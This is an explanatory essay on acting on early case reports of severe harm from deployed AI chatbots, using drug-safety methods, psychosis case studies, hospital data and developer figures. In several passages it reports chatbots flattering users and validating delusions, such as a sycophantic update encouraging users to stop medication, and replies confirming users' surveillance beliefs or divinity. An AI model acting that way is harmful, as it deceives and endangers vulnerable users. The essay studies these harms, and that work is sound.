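# When case reports of severe harm from deployed AI should prompt action before statistics confirm them

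## How severe harms are noticed after a product is released

A company that runs a widely used AI system may receive a few detailed, credible reports that someone died, became psychotic or was injured after using it, while published rates of death, psychosis and injury have not changed. The company must then decide whether to withdraw the product or one feature, change how the system responds, warn users, investigate the cases without making other changes, or do nothing. Makers of drugs, vaccines and medical devices, and the agencies that regulate them, have faced the same decision for decades. Their term for monitoring a product after its release is post-marketing surveillance (for medicines, also pharmacovigilance), and most of the useful vocabulary comes from that field.

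### Why testing misses rare harms

Even careful testing before release can miss rare harms, although sometimes the developer should have found the problem by then.

Suppose a product severely harms a fraction p of the people who use it, and n people try it in testing. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that none of them is severely harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. So testers who see no cases among n people can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

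If nobody in a trial of 3,000 people has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Onakpoya (2017), in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, explains that a researcher needs 3,000 subjects for a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects 1 person in 1,000. Few medicines are tested on many more people than that before they go on sale, and researchers design most trials to detect benefit. For a chatbot, a bound of 1 in 1,000 is close to useless because so many people use it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, use a figure of about 850 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2025. A harm that affected 1 in 1,000 of them would reach 850,000 people.

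The bound also looks weak compared with the normal rate of the harm. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of liver failure. If the same 3,000 are now person-years of follow-up with no cases, the upper limit is 1 per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally occurs at 1 per 100,000 person-years, its rate could have risen almost a hundredfold without anyone noticing.

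The formula also makes the test look more reassuring than it is, because it assumes that the testers would have noticed any case that occurred and that their subjects used the product as the public later will. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 framework, therefore has reviewers ask of any study reporting no serious events how thoroughly the researchers looked, at how many people, and for how long. A psychotic episode that builds over weeks of nightly conversation will not appear in a test that lasts an afternoon, however many people take part.

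### Reports and rates

What testing misses comes to light afterwards in one of two ways. Either somebody notices a case and tells somebody else, or somebody counts.

A *case report* is a detailed account of one person's harm after exposure to a product. A doctor, the patient or a relative may write it. Drug regulators receive a great many of these reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been processing about 6 million a year across seven databases when, in March 2026, it announced a single system to replace those databases. A *case series* collects several case reports and describes them together, without a comparison group. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) is a case series of 185 accounts, some of them second-hand.

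Case reports are good for finding unexpected harms, because nobody has to predict a harm before someone can report it. A good report also gives the order of events, what else was going on in the person's life, and what happened once the exposure stopped. Regulators rely heavily on these reports. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* cites an analysis which found that spontaneous reports contributed to 52% of the FDA's label changes in 2010, compared with 16% for clinical trials.

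Users have also caught a harmful fault in an AI model without any formal reporting system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 without noticing that the new version was badly sycophantic, even encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples online, and the company reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues note that this was lucky, because the fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. A failure that affects a small group, in ways nobody would share, may never get that attention.

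Case reports cannot establish the rate of a harm, however many there are. Many people who are harmed never report it, while others report twice. News coverage leads to more reports, and Hammad and colleagues add that lawsuits do too. For reasons like these, the FDA warned users of its older drug database that they could not use it to calculate how often a reaction occurs. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* also cautions that a popular product may draw more reports simply because more people use it.

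To get from cases to a rate, an analyst needs a *denominator*, which is the number of people exposed or the amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots in search of support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the system encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The number of conversations with bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the total number of conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with bad responses fell from 60% to about a third. These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data to every other chatbot, and they count bad replies, not injuries. Taken together, the total and the share suggest that the systems were becoming safer per conversation while more people were getting bad replies.

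Population monitoring takes a whole group, such as everyone in a health-record system or a sample of all users, and compares how often the harm occurs with the *background rate*, meaning how often it would occur among those users if the product had no effect. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide or become psychotic in any given week for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and some of those will have been chatting with one the night before. Similarly, according to *International Consensus (ICON)*, many events that follow vaccination are coincidences that people blame on the vaccine because of the timing. If a developer acts on such a coincidence, the result is a *false alarm*, meaning action against a suspected harm that the product does not cause.

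Counting can also miss harms. It only covers harms that someone has already decided to count, and it can miss a small excess that falls within ordinary variation or a large excess confined to a small group. A more basic obstacle for AI is that health records seldom show who used which system, and the companies that do know keep the data to themselves. Reiter complains in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that vendors treat usage data and user feedback as commercial secrets.

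Even good data on use may not show whether heavy chatbot use causes harm, because people who are already becoming unwell may spend more time with a chatbot. Hammad and colleagues describe a similar problem with antidepressants. Severe depression leads to both a prescription and suicidal thoughts, so the drug and the thoughts appear together whether or not one causes the other.

In practice, the two methods tend to be used in sequence. According to Dai and colleagues, individual doctors first noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Guided by these cases, researchers later analysed the national vaccine reports and found that the added risk was among younger men.

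Information at that in-between stage is called a *signal*, meaning that it suggests a possible causal link that deserves investigation but is not yet established. In best-practice guidance for its staff, the FDA (2024) counts information as a signal when the link is likely enough to justify further action to verify it. According to *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders*, the evidence behind a signal can range from a single report to a randomised trial. Someone told only that "there is a signal" therefore learns very little about how strong the case is.

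### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement over case reports comes from people answering different questions: whether the product contributed to a particular person's harm, whether it raises the rate of harm across its users, and whether anyone should act now.

In 2014 teaching slides for ADVAC, a vaccinology course, Halsey distinguishes two meanings of the claim that a vaccine "causes" an event. It can mean that the vaccine was a factor in one patient's illness, or that it increases the risk in a population. A chatbot could likewise contribute to one person's illness without measurably increasing the risk in a population. It might deepen one man's delusions and contribute to his breakdown, but persuade several other people to see a doctor, so that the total number of breakdowns falls. Or it might harm a few hundred people among hundreds of millions, raising the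 rate by too little for any survey to detect.

A careful study can also establish that a product causes harm without identifying which cases it caused. If the product raises the rate of some harm by a fifth, one in every six cases among users is extra, but nothing may distinguish that case from the other five.

The two questions are connected, however. When FDA reviewers judge a single report, they consider the timing, whether similar products have caused the same harm, whether a mechanism is plausible, the quality of the information and other explanations. The World Health Organization's criteria for an individual vaccine case, which *Importance of Examining Incidentality in Vaccine Safety Assessment* lists, also include evidence from populations. This is reasonable, because it is hard to judge whether a chatbot contributed to one person's breakdown without knowing whether chatbots contribute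 to breakdowns at all. But it puts the first people to report a new harm at a disadvantage, because there is no population evidence yet.

According to the FDA guidance, a well-documented case of a rare event that is usually drug-related can strongly suggest, or even establish, that the drug caused it. So can a well-documented positive *rechallenge*, in which the harm returns when a patient who has recovered takes the drug again.

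Whether to act now depends on the drawbacks of acting as well as on what caused the harm. Each possible step has an *action threshold*, the probability of real harm above which the step is worth taking. Preserving the conversation logs and contacting the family takes little effort, so a small probability is enough. Withdrawing a product that millions of people find useful requires a much higher probability, unless the harm is grave or common enough to outweigh the loss.

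Drug regulators already work somewhat like this. The FDA allows its reviewers a lower threshold for flagging a signal when the event is serious or when they know little about the product's safety. The agency's possible responses range from posting a potential signal on its website, to new studies and label changes, to formal programmes for managing a drug's risks. A developer who tells a grieving family that "causation has not been established" may be right about the first two questions without answering the last.

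### How AI differs from a drug

Most of this applies to AI systems, but drug surveillance assumes that the product stays the same, whereas a chatbot changes with each update. Using OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave the response OpenAI wanted in about 40% of difficult conversations on suicide and self-harm up to July 2025, about 80% in August and September, and about 92% over the rest of the year.

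Because developers can update an AI system after release, a report of harm may describe a version that is no longer in use by the time anyone reads it. The fault may be gone, but the next update may introduce a new one that earlier safety data would not reflect. A developer that can reverse an update within days can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a company that has to recall a drug from pharmacies.

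Drugs are prescribed at a specified dose, but chatbot use ranges from a minute to hours a day. Mengesha and colleagues note that the suicides in the news often followed thousands of messages, and that models differ in how much their responses degrade over long conversations. The number of weekly users, the figure companies most like to publish, is therefore a poor denominator for a rate of harm, because it counts someone who asked for a recipe the same as someone who talked all night. If the harm falls mainly on people who have long conversations, the rate across all users will look tiny however dangerous those conversations are.

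Investigators of AI harms often have a better record of what happened than investigators of drug reactions, who depend on memory, clinical notes and perhaps a blood test. A chatbot often leaves a full transcript, which Dai and colleagues treat as natural content for a report about ChatGPT, though they acknowledge that it will not always be available. With a transcript, an investigator can read exactly what the system wrote and check whether it came before or after the first signs of illness, but cannot tell what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

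### Three positions

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what the company with its handful of reports should do. Some think it should act on the first severe and credible cases, much as some hospitals investigate any *sentinel event*, an event so serious that a single occurrence triggers an inquiry. Others would wait until the rate among users clearly exceeds the background rate, because striking cases mislead and restrictions also harm people. Others would match the response to the evidence, taking easy, reversible steps early and more burdensome ones only as the evidence gets stronger.

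## What has been reported about deployed AI, and what larger datasets show

People who hold these three positions are arguing over the same evidence, nearly all of it about chatbots and mental health. Much of it concerns psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that usually involves hallucinations or delusions (false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them). *AI psychosis* is an informal label for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use, not a diagnosis.

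### A patient and her chat logs

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first cases of this kind to appear in a psychiatric journal, that of a 26-year-old woman with new psychosis. The team, from the University of California, San Francisco, had her chat logs as well as her medical history.

The woman worked in medicine and understood how language models work, though she had never used a chatbot. She took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant and had been diagnosed with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had no history of psychosis or mania. After an on-call stint that left her 36 hours short of sleep, she started using GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. Some of her questions were mundane, but she also asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, and whether he had left behind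 an AI version of himself for her to find.

She stayed up another night pressing ChatGPT for more. It wrote that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother. The delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

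Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She resumed using ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her first stay, short of sleep again after a flight, she had another episode of delusions and spent three days in hospital. This relapse is limited evidence that the chatbot contributed, because she was also taking the stimulant again and had lost sleep.

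Pierre and colleagues do not settle on one explanation. They conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped to form the first set of delusions, whereas a television or radio is usually just something a patient has delusions about. They also point to her mood disorder, the stimulant, the lack of sleep and her long-standing tendency towards "magical thinking", and they note that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT.

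Other clinicians have attributed a smaller role to the chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the treating team saw it as one of several things that affected how their patient behaved, engaged with treatment and got worse, but not as the primary cause of the psychosis.

Clinicians also differ on how often they see such patients. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the *New York Times* about their experiences, mostly bad, with patients and chatbots, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* in Becker's Behavioral Health. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies, and thought chatbot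 use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes.

John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, had a different experience. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that he expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came. He finds that emergency departments and outpatient clinics look very different from the press coverage. Both accounts could easily be true, because a reporter who asks for stories hears from the clinicians who have one, and a specialist in psychosis will meet patients who never come to a general clinic.

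### News stories and a support group's reports

Most of the public knows about these cases from the news. For their 2026 review, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon searched Google News for articles in English or French that linked a specific person's psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. They screened the first 100 results for each query and kept 71 articles, which described only 36 cases.

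The paper's abstract lists suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases" and psychiatric hospitalisation in 12. There were only 36 cases altogether, so the 61 must be articles, and a death covered by ten outlets would count ten times. The same problem affects the comparison by age, in which 19 of 21 entries about minors were fatal, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. The difference may mean that chatbots are more dangerous to minors, or only that editors give more space to a teenager's death than to a teenager's stay in hospital.

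The review is more useful for showing what evidence the reporters had. The evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of the 61 articles, and a police or medical document in only one. "Alleged" was the most common causal word. Chung and colleagues did not try to verify any of the events, so the 36 cases should not be cited as confirmed. Chat logs rarely contain a psychiatric history, and a family or its lawyer may have chosen which pages to release.

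*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* draws on a web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. The form received 237 responses between August 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at King's College London removed duplicates and entries with too little detail, which left 95 people writing about themselves and 90 about a relative, partner or friend.

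Pairs of clinicians read each account and judged that 102 of the 185 described delusions. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the beliefs. More than half of all the accounts mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a broken relationship, and about one in six mentioned a lost job. Four accounts, all second-hand, described a death by suicide. Only eight mentioned recovery.

The clinicians had no medical records and often disagreed. Before a third rater stepped in, their agreement on whether delusions were present was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suspected a first mental illness in 45% of reports, but their agreement on that question was only 0.35, so these judgments are weak evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill.

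The form probably shaped the answers. Relatives had to say whether the person had described the AI as conscious, alive or real, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions (47 of 102). The researchers found a psychiatric diagnosis in about a third of all the reports, but the relatives' form had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among people writing about themselves, the figure was 52 of 95, which is probably closer to the true rate.

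In most reports that gave a date, the trouble began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update that April and also let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats, so the timing is consistent with a fault in the product. The researchers note that it is also consistent with growing use. In addition, the form opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered the events of that spring and summer best.

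The head of the Human Line Project is a co-author, and two of the King's researchers have OpenAI funding for other work, so readers could suspect a bias toward either overstating or understating the harm. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and make no claim about how common the harm is or what causes it.

### Searches of hospital records

None of these collections has a denominator. Hospital records can supply one, and psychiatrists in Denmark and Tennessee have searched theirs.

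The Danish search covered the public psychiatric services of a region with about 1.4 million residents. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the team searched more than ten million clinical notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 on nearly 54,000 patients. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings generated with ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients, and two researchers read them all.

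The team identified 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences. Eleven of them had worsening delusions. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, five involved an eating disorder, and a few involved mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The team also counted good effects, which few others have done. Thirty-two patients had used a chatbot in ways that looked constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and another 20 had used one for practical tasks.

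Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives about 1 patient in 1,400. The search misses cases at several points, so this is not the rate of harm among patients who use chatbots. Staff in these services do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the patient has to bring the subject up. The clinician must then think the chatbot use worth recording and use one of the search terms. The search would not have found a note that a patient "talks to Gemini all night."

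Only 126 patients, about 1 in 430, had any mention of a chatbot in their records, good or bad. By the end of 2025 roughly one person in ten worldwide was using ChatGPT every week, so the true share of these patients using a chatbot must have been far higher. The 38 leaves out harmed patients whom nobody asked, and the 54,000 includes many people who never used a chatbot. Both errors make the rate look too low. On the other hand, some of the 38 might have got worse anyway, as the researchers acknowledge.

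Notes that mention potentially harmful chatbot use became more common over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. A clinician who has just read about AI psychosis is more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answer. More patients were also using chatbots each year, so the number of notes could grow even if the risk to each user did not. Notes about harmless use offer a partial check, because awareness and wider use should increase those too.

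Østergaard still thinks there are many more cases than these 38, and that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He had warned in 2023, before there were any cases, that chatbots might feed delusions. He advises clinicians to ask patients about their chatbot use, which takes little effort and would also improve the records.

The Tennessee study is larger and more recent. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center records from December 2022 to April 2026. According to their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis, and had three raters read the notes.

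That left 73 patients. The raters classed 28 as having AI psychosis and 17 as having had neutral interactions with AI. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but nothing in their notes suggested that they had ever talked to a chatbot. Patients have long built delusions around new technology, so a case report about a patient who believes ChatGPT is watching her may describe someone who has never used it.

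Among the 28 patients with AI psychosis, the chatbot had most often worsened existing symptoms (64%). In 21% it was only the subject of the delusions, and it rarely set off new symptoms. Yet 61% of these patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using it, so the existing symptoms often belonged to an illness that had begun only recently. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026) that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

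How rare this was depends on which group of patients the 28 came from, and the sources differ on that. Psychiatric News reports that they were among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt, a rate of 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700. Bergson and colleagues describe the 0.013% as the rate among patients diagnosed with psychosis. Most people in mental health care are not psychotic, so if the 215,712 includes patients with depression and anxiety, the share of psychotic patients affected was well above 0.013%.

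This search will have missed cases for the same reasons as the Danish one. The Vanderbilt psychologist in the *New York Times* report had seen seven patients with escalating delusions in a single year, a quarter as many as the search found across the whole medical centre in more than three years. She may see an unusual number of such patients, but we would also expect this difference if many cases were never recorded in the notes in a searchable form.

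Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing suggests a link to GPT-4o, but less strongly than it first appears. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so even spacing would have put 16 cases there, and both chatbot use and clinicians' awareness were growing. The later cases also did not necessarily involve GPT-4o. "ChatGPT" was the matching search word for only 15 of the 28, and ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5 for roughly the last eight months. The better reason to suspect GPT-4o is that it performed particularly badly in extended conversations in simulation studies that Bergson and colleagues cite.

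### What the developers have counted

Hospital records leave out everyone who never reaches a hospital. Developers can examine conversations from all their users, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With some 850 million weekly users, that would be around 600,000 and 1.3 million people each week, respectively.

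Neither number measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. The 0.15% includes people who were already suicidal when they opened the app and whom the chatbot steered to a helpline. Someone who believed a chatbot's flattery about their new theory of physics, and lost their savings as a result, might not be counted in either number.

The estimates are also less certain than two decimal places imply. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system must accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. If 1 user in 10,000 were in a psychotic crisis, and the system caught every one of them but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the rest, it would flag about 11 users in 10,000, ten of them by mistake. The published figure would then be about eleven times the true rate. OpenAI does not give an error rate for its estimates and warns that they may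 change materially as its methods improve.

Researchers at Anthropic instead rated the conversations themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model first removed those that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI.

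Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* reports severe potential to distort beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), or about 1,100 in the sample. In one group of these, Claude answered users who thought they were under surveillance with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

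Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about 700. This is closer to a count of harm than anything in OpenAI's post, but a false belief is not the same as an illness, and nobody could follow these users to learn what happened to them. They think the real figure is probably higher, because people who regret acting on a chatbot's advice seldom return to say so.

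Some of these numbers are less precise than their decimals suggest. The "severe" category includes both confirming a user's delusion and giving fabricated information, so some of the 0.076% may be ordinary made-up facts. To check the larger model, the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every severe conversation as moderate would pass.

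Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had sent in as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the kind of person who sends feedback may also have changed, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause. At the time, users gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer that relies on users to complain would miss much of the problem.

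The similarity between OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted people whose messages suggested a crisis in a given week, and Anthropic counted single conversations in which the exchange could mislead someone. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but it is hard to see how. OpenAI's figure is five times as large and includes people who show signs of psychosis for any reason, while the Vanderbilt raters counted only patients whose psychosis they connected to a chatbot.

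### National figures

The number of suicides in the United States barely changed between 2024 and 2025. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026), a report from the national statistics office, counted 48,824 in 2024 and 48,789 in 2025, a drop of 35. The 2025 count was provisional, based on death records received by May 2026. *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (KFF, 2026), from a health policy research group, used a later count, available by September, and found nearly 250 more deaths in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of about half a percent. The two counts differ by about 280 deaths, several times the number of cases that Chung and colleagues found in the news.

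Over a longer period, suicides fell from a peak in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, through 2024, according to KFF. The rate had been above 14 per 100,000 people since 2021 but dropped to 13.7 in 2024, according to provisional figures in Newsday.

*Proportion of ED Visits for Suspected Suicide Down From 2021 to 2025* (Gotkine, 2026) reports that suspected suicide attempts also made up a shrinking share of emergency department visits, with the largest declines among adolescents and females. This is weaker evidence than the death counts, because the share can fall when visits for other reasons increase. Together, the figures make a large, general rise in suicide very unlikely, but a small one could easily go undetected.

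Psychosis is much harder to track because, unlike a death, its onset isn't recorded on a certificate. In pooled studies from before ChatGPT, about 27 per 100,000 people developed a psychotic disorder each year. If ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users developed psychotic disorders at that rate, there would be more than 4,000 new cases among them in any given week even if the chatbot had no effect. No up-to-date national series has surfaced to show whether the rate has changed since.

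No known study compares rates of psychosis or suicide before and after chatbots spread. The clinicians who reported the substance-induced case call for long-term population studies of this kind. A regional health service like the one in Denmark would be a good place to start if its staff began recording who uses a chatbot.

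## The case for acting on the first severe reports

Such a study would take years, and people who favour acting on the first severe reports do not think a developer should wait for it. Hospitals have the longest experience with this kind of rule. One death can oblige hospital staff to investigate and correct what they find, though it rarely obliges them to stop providing the treatment.

### One death, one inquiry

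Rutstein, Berenberg and colleagues (1976), in *Measuring the quality of medical care*, proposed judging medical care by the illnesses and deaths that should not have happened. They listed conditions for which a single case would justify asking, "Why did it happen?" For other conditions, a single case or death was not enough, and they looked for a critical increase in the rate.

The case for acting on a first report depends on whether good care would normally have prevented the harm. Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues (1983), in *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)*, define a sentinel health event as a preventable disease, disability or untimely death that serves as a warning of a possible fault in care. If a harm almost never happens when care is good, one case is evidence that something went wrong, even before anyone can calculate how often it happens.

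The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and other health care providers, adopted a formal policy on sentinel events in 1996. The home care edition of its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines a sentinel event as one that reaches a patient and results in death, severe harm or permanent harm, and that is not primarily related to the natural course of the patient's illness.

After a sentinel event, the provider must tell the family and its own leaders, and start investigating immediately. It must work out the causes, usually through a root cause analysis, which traces an event back to the decisions and conditions that allowed it. The provider must complete the analysis and a plan for corrective action within 45 business days of learning of the event. A provider that is unsure whether an event qualifies must analyse it anyway. A sentinel event does not affect a provider's accreditation,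 but wilfully failing to respond to one can.

One item on the Joint Commission's list, suicide within seven days of discharge from a hospital ward or emergency department, is close to the problem AI developers face. The provider must investigate every such death, even though some of the patients would have died whatever the staff did. Nobody first has to show that discharging patients raises the suicide rate, and the provider can keep discharging people while it investigates.

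An AI developer could adopt much the same rule. If a user died by suicide within days of discussing it with a chatbot, the company would preserve the conversation, establish which version of the model was running and find out why the safeguards had or had not worked. A hospital usually knows who its patients are and often hears when one dies, but a developer may learn of a death only from a relative, a reporter or a lawyer.

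### Cases that prove the cause

An inquiry can begin before anyone knows what caused the harm. Aronson and Hauben (2006) go further in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, arguing that some individual reports establish the cause without a formal study to confirm them. Hauben worked in risk management at the drug company Pfizer at the time, so the argument came partly from within the industry.

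In the clearest cases, the drug itself forms the injury. If a laboratory finds that a patient's urinary stone consists mostly of triamterene, a drug the patient was taking, the stone could not have formed without the drug. A stone with only a little triamterene is much weaker evidence, because the drug may have settled on an existing stone.

Sometimes the location or pattern of an injury is enough to show what caused it, as when a chemotherapy drug leaks out of a vein and damages the tissue around it. Doctors can also reproduce certain reactions deliberately. If they suspect that a drug makes a patient's skin react to light, they can apply the drug to some patches of skin and an inactive substance to others, expose only some of the patches to ultraviolet light, and compare the results. Infections are the remaining category. A patient given a product containing live bacteria may develop sepsis,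 and tests can show that the bacteria in the patient are the ones in the product.

Aronson and Hauben liken these cases to catching a criminal in the act or finding the suspect's DNA at the scene. Many case reports are weak because they rely on the harm having followed soon after the drug, but none of these proofs does. Aronson and Hauben still think studies are needed to measure the risk, since a stone made of triamterene shows that the drug can cause stones but not how often it does.

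Some harms from AI could meet this standard. Suppose a chatbot identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible, the user eats it, and the hospital finds that mushroom's toxin in the user's blood. Nobody would need to compare poisoning rates among users and non-users to link the poisoning to the chatbot's answer.

Psychosis is harder, because it leaves no physical trace of its cause. The closest equivalent to the skin test would be to rerun the conversation on the same version of the model and on a different one. This could show that one version reliably tells a frightened user that the surveillance is real and the other does not, but not that the reply made the user ill. Aronson and Hauben say their list is probably incomplete, but nobody seems to have proposed a category that a psychotic episode would fit.

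### Thalidomide

The history of thalidomide is the best-known argument for acting on a few cases. The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched the drug in 1957 as a non-toxic sedative called Contergan. The Distillers Company sold it in Britain and Australia as Distaval, and some doctors prescribed it for morning sickness. Neither company had tested it in pregnant animals.

William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered three babies with severely malformed limbs between 4 May and 8 June 1961. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, he had not seen such a case before at his hospital, which had 4,000 births a year. EDSITEment's *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*, an extract from a book by Jennifer Vanderbes, reports that the nurses were already worried about a surge of miscarriages since the start of the year, many with odd malformations and all among McBride's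 patients. The night supervisor, Patricia Sparrow, told him. He went through the three mothers' records and found only one drug in common, Distaval, which he had praised in a letter to the manufacturer that May.

McBride wanted to run animal experiments, but the hospital's medical superintendent had the drug removed from the pharmacy that June without waiting for them. In Vanderbes's account, Distillers' sales manager in Australia found McBride's theory preposterous, reasoning that someone would have noticed such a thing because the drug had been on sale in England and other countries for years.

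In Germany, a paediatrician named Wiedemann had seen four children with such limb defects between 1950 and 1959, and then 13 in ten months. In August 1961 another paediatrician, Weicker, collected 20 cases and found that five of the mothers mentioned Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide. He dropped the possible link because someone had told him, wrongly, that thalidomide was widely used in the United States, where there were no such cases. He would have done better to trust the five mothers' reports than a false claim about how widely the drug was used.

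In November, a third German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, visited two families on consecutive days and heard about Contergan from both. He phoned Grünenthal, then wrote to the company on 16 November that the drug should not be sold until someone had conclusively shown it to be safe, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*. The company's representatives warned him of legal consequences if his accusations were false. On 24 November they agreed to a label warning against use in pregnancy. Two days later a newspaper published the story, and within hours Grünenthal announced it was withdrawing the drug. It told the West German medical association that it had done so "because press reports have undermined the basis of scientific discussion".

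Distillers also withdrew the drug. The company told doctors that it had two reports from overseas and none from Britain. It said the evidence was circumstantial, but that it had no alternative to withdrawing the drug pending further investigation.

Neither McBride nor Lenz had published a letter about thalidomide in *The Lancet* by then. McBride's appeared on 16 December 1961 and gave no number of cases. He wrote that almost 20% of babies whose mothers took thalidomide during pregnancy had multiple severe abnormalities, whereas about 1.5% of all babies have some abnormality. Lenz's *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (1962) reported 52 malformed infants whose mothers had taken the drug in early pregnancy.

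The dates do not support popular accounts, which tend to blame Grünenthal's stalling for most of the harm, or the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, which says the company took years to give in after warnings from Lenz and McBride. Grünenthal held out against Lenz for about ten days. The longer delay followed McBride's warning, since more than five months passed between his third case and the withdrawal. It is unclear who was at fault. Lenz said in a 1992 lecture, excerpted in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*, that reports of how Distillers' Australian staff reacted conflict and that no documents support them. Distillers' head office received the news on 21 November. Lenz had warned that each month's delay would harm dozens more babies, so Distillers and Grünenthal might have spared a hundred or more if they had acted on the three Sydney cases in June.

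Far more time was lost before anyone connected thalidomide to the birth defects. The first child harmed by the drug was born on Christmas Day 1956, four and a half years before McBride became suspicious. A company cannot act on harm that nobody has reported, but better reporting might have shortened the delay, and several countries later set up reporting systems.

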